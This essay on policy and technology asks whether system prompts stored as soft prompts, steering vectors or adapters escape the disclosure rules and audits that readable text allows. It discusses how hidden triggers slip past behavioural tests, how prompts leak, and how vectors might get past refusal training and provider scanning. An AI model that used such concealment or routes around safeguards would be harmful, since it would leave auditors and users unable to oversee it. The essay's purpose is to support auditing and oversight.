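US federal purchasing rules treat a system prompt as something a vendor can disclose. Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), applies to language models that agencies buy. It bars developers from intentionally building in partisan or ideological judgments unless a user's prompt calls for them or the user can readily see them. Vendors can disclose such judgments by sharing the system prompt, specifications, evaluations or other relevant documents. The order also directs officials to avoid requiring disclosure of model weights where practicable.

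The basic prohibition applies however a developer stores an instruction. A political slant hidden in a soft prompt would break the rule just as one hidden in text would, because users couldn't readily see either. The form matters more when an agency tries to detect such a slant.

Russell Vought, director of the Office of Management and Budget, issued the detailed guidance, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, on 11 December 2025. It requires agencies to request four things from every vendor: an acceptable use policy; summary documents about the model, system or data; guidance for users; and a way to report bad answers. The system prompt is not on this list, but an agency that decides it needs more information may also ask about "system-level prompts that provide natural language instructions to the model".

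Read literally, this excludes soft prompts and steering vectors, which contain no natural language. But the memo's list only gives examples, and it also includes any actions during training that affect how factual the answers are. An agency could use that item to ask about a fine-tuned instruction, and perhaps about learned vectors too.

Another item applies to vendors who sell a model that another company developed, and covers additional controls on the model's output, such as system prompts and fine-tuning. The wording seems to cover LoRA adapters, which are a form of fine-tuning, as well as soft prompts and steering vectors, which are clearly additional controls. The item would apply to a company that adapts Llama for an agency, but not to a developer that sells its own model directly.

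Even then, the agency might receive only a description. The memo advises against requiring sensitive technical data such as weights, and a vendor could argue that adapters and vectors count as such data. Most officials could make little use of the numbers, but an agency without them would have to trust the description. Lawfare criticises the memo for giving vendors flexibility over what they provide and letting them evaluate themselves. The memo expires after two years unless the director extends it.

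The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026) turns the guidance into a contract clause. On request, a contractor must provide enough information to describe any system prompts and safety policies that materially affect the model's behaviour. A contractor that has modified another company's model must also be ready to report the nature of the changes and how it expects them to affect behaviour. This second requirement would cover a vector or an adapter as well as a text prompt. The clause also requires regular tests for bias. It does not apply to contracts for managing and operating the department's sites.

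The General Services Administration, which runs purchasing programmes for the whole government, has proposed a more limited duty in *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026), a draft that was open for comment until 3 August. According to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026), the draft lists system prompts as one way that companies adapt models, but would not require contractors to disclose source code, model weights or trade secrets. Some companies might claim their system prompts as trade secrets, which would let them withhold even ordinary text.

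The closest European equivalent is the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies sign voluntarily. The passage that the Future of Life Institute quotes requires signatories to report how they intend a model to operate, including the principles it should follow, how it should rank different instructions, the topics it should refuse and its system prompt. A company that replaced its system prompt with vectors might claim to have no prompt to provide, but it would still have to supply the other three items.

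State laws on advanced AI take a different approach. New York's RAISE Act, for example, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Those duties apply however a developer stores its instructions, but complying with them wouldn't reveal a particular assistant's instructions.

### The case against unreadable instructions

The argument against replacing text with vectors or weights is that an unreadable instruction can carry a bias or a commercial motive. Reviewers would have to infer the instruction from the model's behaviour, and their tests would miss behaviour that appears rarely.

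A hidden instruction can almost certainly carry a bias. Grok's instruction about Musk carried one in text, and a developer could train vectors on the answers that instruction produced. Pape and colleagues acknowledge that prompt obfuscation could be misused. The developer doesn't need to intend any harm, either. Ramati's group found that soft prompts had picked up accidental clues from their training data, and these clues would not have appeared in any written instruction.

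Reviewers also largely have to rely on behaviour. Methods for recovering instructions from vectors and weights can often identify a broad subject, but they are much less reliable for exact rules, and most need access that outsiders lack. Reviewers can't count on developers to publish test results either. The University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* describes a survey of 30 AI agents, of which 25 did not disclose internal safety results and 23 provided no data from third-party testing.

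How easily a rare behaviour escapes depends on what reviewers already suspect. Suppose a cooking assistant recommends a particular brand of knife in 20% of conversations about kitchen equipment, and a hidden rule raises this to 30% when the user mentions sushi. A reviewer who suspects sushi can compare conversations that mention it with similar ones that don't. The number needed in each group is approximately:

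n = 7.84 × (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.7) / (0.3 − 0.2)² = 290

The factor 7.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting the difference and a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is no difference. So even a reviewer who knows which trigger to test needs about 580 conversations to detect the sushi instruction, which they could simply read in a text prompt. A reviewer who has to consider 50 possible triggers needs about 14,500 conversations that mention them, plus a comparison group, and should expect two or three false alarms.

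A more blatant rule would be easier to find. If the assistant recommended the knife every time someone mentioned sushi, a reviewer who thought to test that would need only a few conversations. The argument is therefore strongest for subtle effects with unusual triggers. Paired tests, which the US guidance gives as an example of a bias evaluation, work best for biases that someone has already thought of, such as treating two political parties differently.

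### Replies to the argument

Most text prompts are already secret, but replacing them with vectors would still make instructions harder for outsiders to read. Six of the eight companies in the Future of Life Institute's comparison published nothing, so the change would not reduce their official disclosure. However, secret text often becomes public anyway, as it did for 1,064 of the 1,200 applications that Yang's group tested, and vectors would end this unofficial disclosure. An official or a court can also demand a text prompt and understand it without technical help, but a vector would be less useful to them.

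Another reply is that a published prompt never described everything in the model. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) reports that in tests from April 2025, Grok no longer repeated its earlier criticism of Musk and Trump, although xAI said the prompt had not changed. The Decoder suggests that xAI may have used fine-tuning or adjusted the output probabilities, but the change might also have had other causes, such as Grok finding different sources. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* gives xAI no points for basic information about its models, despite its published prompts.

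This reply is correct, but the prompt is still useful. If the text really was the same, that rules out one explanation for the change and gives outsiders a reason to ask about the others. An xAI engineer replied "Good point" to The Decoder's call for more openness about such controls. If the prompt had been a list of vectors, outsiders could at most have checked whether the numbers had changed, not what a change meant.

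The most promising reply is that a developer can publish the source text even if the application uses vectors. Users would then know the intended rules, and competitors would get the text but not the trained vectors. This reveals the wording, so it would suit a developer who uses vectors to save computation or make the assistant more reliable. A developer who wants secrecy could instead show the text only to a regulator or auditor.

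But vectors only approximate the text, sometimes poorly, so someone has to check that they match. Pape and colleagues consider it generally infeasible to measure directly whether two prompts do the same thing, so they compare the two prompts' answers to a sample of messages. An auditor could do the same and add messages designed to trigger every rule in the text.

This would catch many rules that the vectors lost, but it might miss one that the developer added. Suppose the developer publishes the two sentences about cooking but trains the vectors on answers from a longer prompt that also promotes the knife. An auditor who tests both sentences will find that the assistant follows them, but will have no reason from the text to ask about sushi.

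For a stronger check, the auditor could repeat the training. They would use the published text to generate new answers to the developer's training messages, then train vectors from the same starting values with the same settings. If the results matched the vectors in use, it would be very unlikely that the developer had trained them on answers from a longer prompt. This should be practical, since Cao's group needed only about 27 minutes to train a steering vector.

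The developer would have to hand over the vectors, the training messages and access to the model, and keep careful records. An honest developer might also fail the test, because small rounding differences between processors can grow during training. The auditor would then have to compare the two sets of vectors by their effects, which brings back the problem of rare behaviour. With text, the auditor would only have to compare two files.

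### Should providers accept vectors from customers?

In their March 2026 position paper, Yang and colleagues at Salesforce argue for wider use of vectors for the sake of convenience and control, not to hide instructions. They say developers tend to fix each new problem by adding another instruction or example to a text prompt. The prompt grows long and fragile, costs more to run, and leaves less room for the user's material. They want developers to collect examples of good answers instead and use them to optimise a short sequence of vectors.

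They accept that fine-tuning suits a few stable, valuable tasks. For many tasks that change often, they prefer vectors because one copy of the model can serve them all, with no new weights to train and manage. They also accept that text is easy to read and works well for quick prototypes, but argue that ease of use doesn't make it a good way to manage hundreds of tasks. Their sentiment test doesn't settle this because it didn't measure the work of maintaining either kind of prompt.

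On security, their argument that an attacker with black-box access learns only what appears in the outputs leads them to call vectors "risk-equivalent" to text. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, each output token carries at most log₂(128,000), or about 17 bits. The limit for a series of queries is therefore:

information revealed ≤ number of queries × tokens per answer × 17 bits

This limit is the same for text and vectors, but it is too high to offer much protection. A single 100-token answer can carry 1,700 bits, and the ten-token cooking instruction contains at most 170, so the whole prompt could leak in one answer. How much leaks depends on how easily an attacker can find an input that makes the model reveal the prompt, which may differ between text and vectors.

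Their argument also concerns what an attacker can learn, which is different from what an attacker can make the model do. Every text prompt can be written as a sequence of embeddings, so a service that accepts any vectors also accepts the equivalent of any text, plus many inputs that no text can produce. For any kind of harmful answer, it follows that:

highest probability using vectors ≥ highest probability using text

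The paper doesn't measure the difference, which could be small. Providers usually train models to refuse harmful requests written in text, and that training may work less well on vectors unlike any token's embedding. If the service runs an open model, an attacker could also train the vectors with gradients on their own computer before sending them.

Providers would also lose a safeguard. They can scan a customer's text prompt for instructions to run a scam, but they can't scan a vector the same way, and Khashabi's group showed that the words nearest to a vector can describe an unrelated task. Monitoring the model's answers would still work. Yang and colleagues assume that providers will keep monitoring and query limits in place. They call for "constrained" access rather than a service that accepts any input, but don't say which constraints would stop a harmful vector.

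They answer objections about security and about whether text is already good enough, but not about auditing. In one respect, their proposal makes auditing harder than prompt obfuscation does. An obfuscated prompt starts as a written instruction, which the developer can keep and disclose. Vectors optimised on examples may never have had a source text, so the examples would be the closest thing to a readable instruction. An auditor could look for a pattern in them, such as a brand of knife that keeps appearing, but would have to infer the rule without a statement of what the developer intended.
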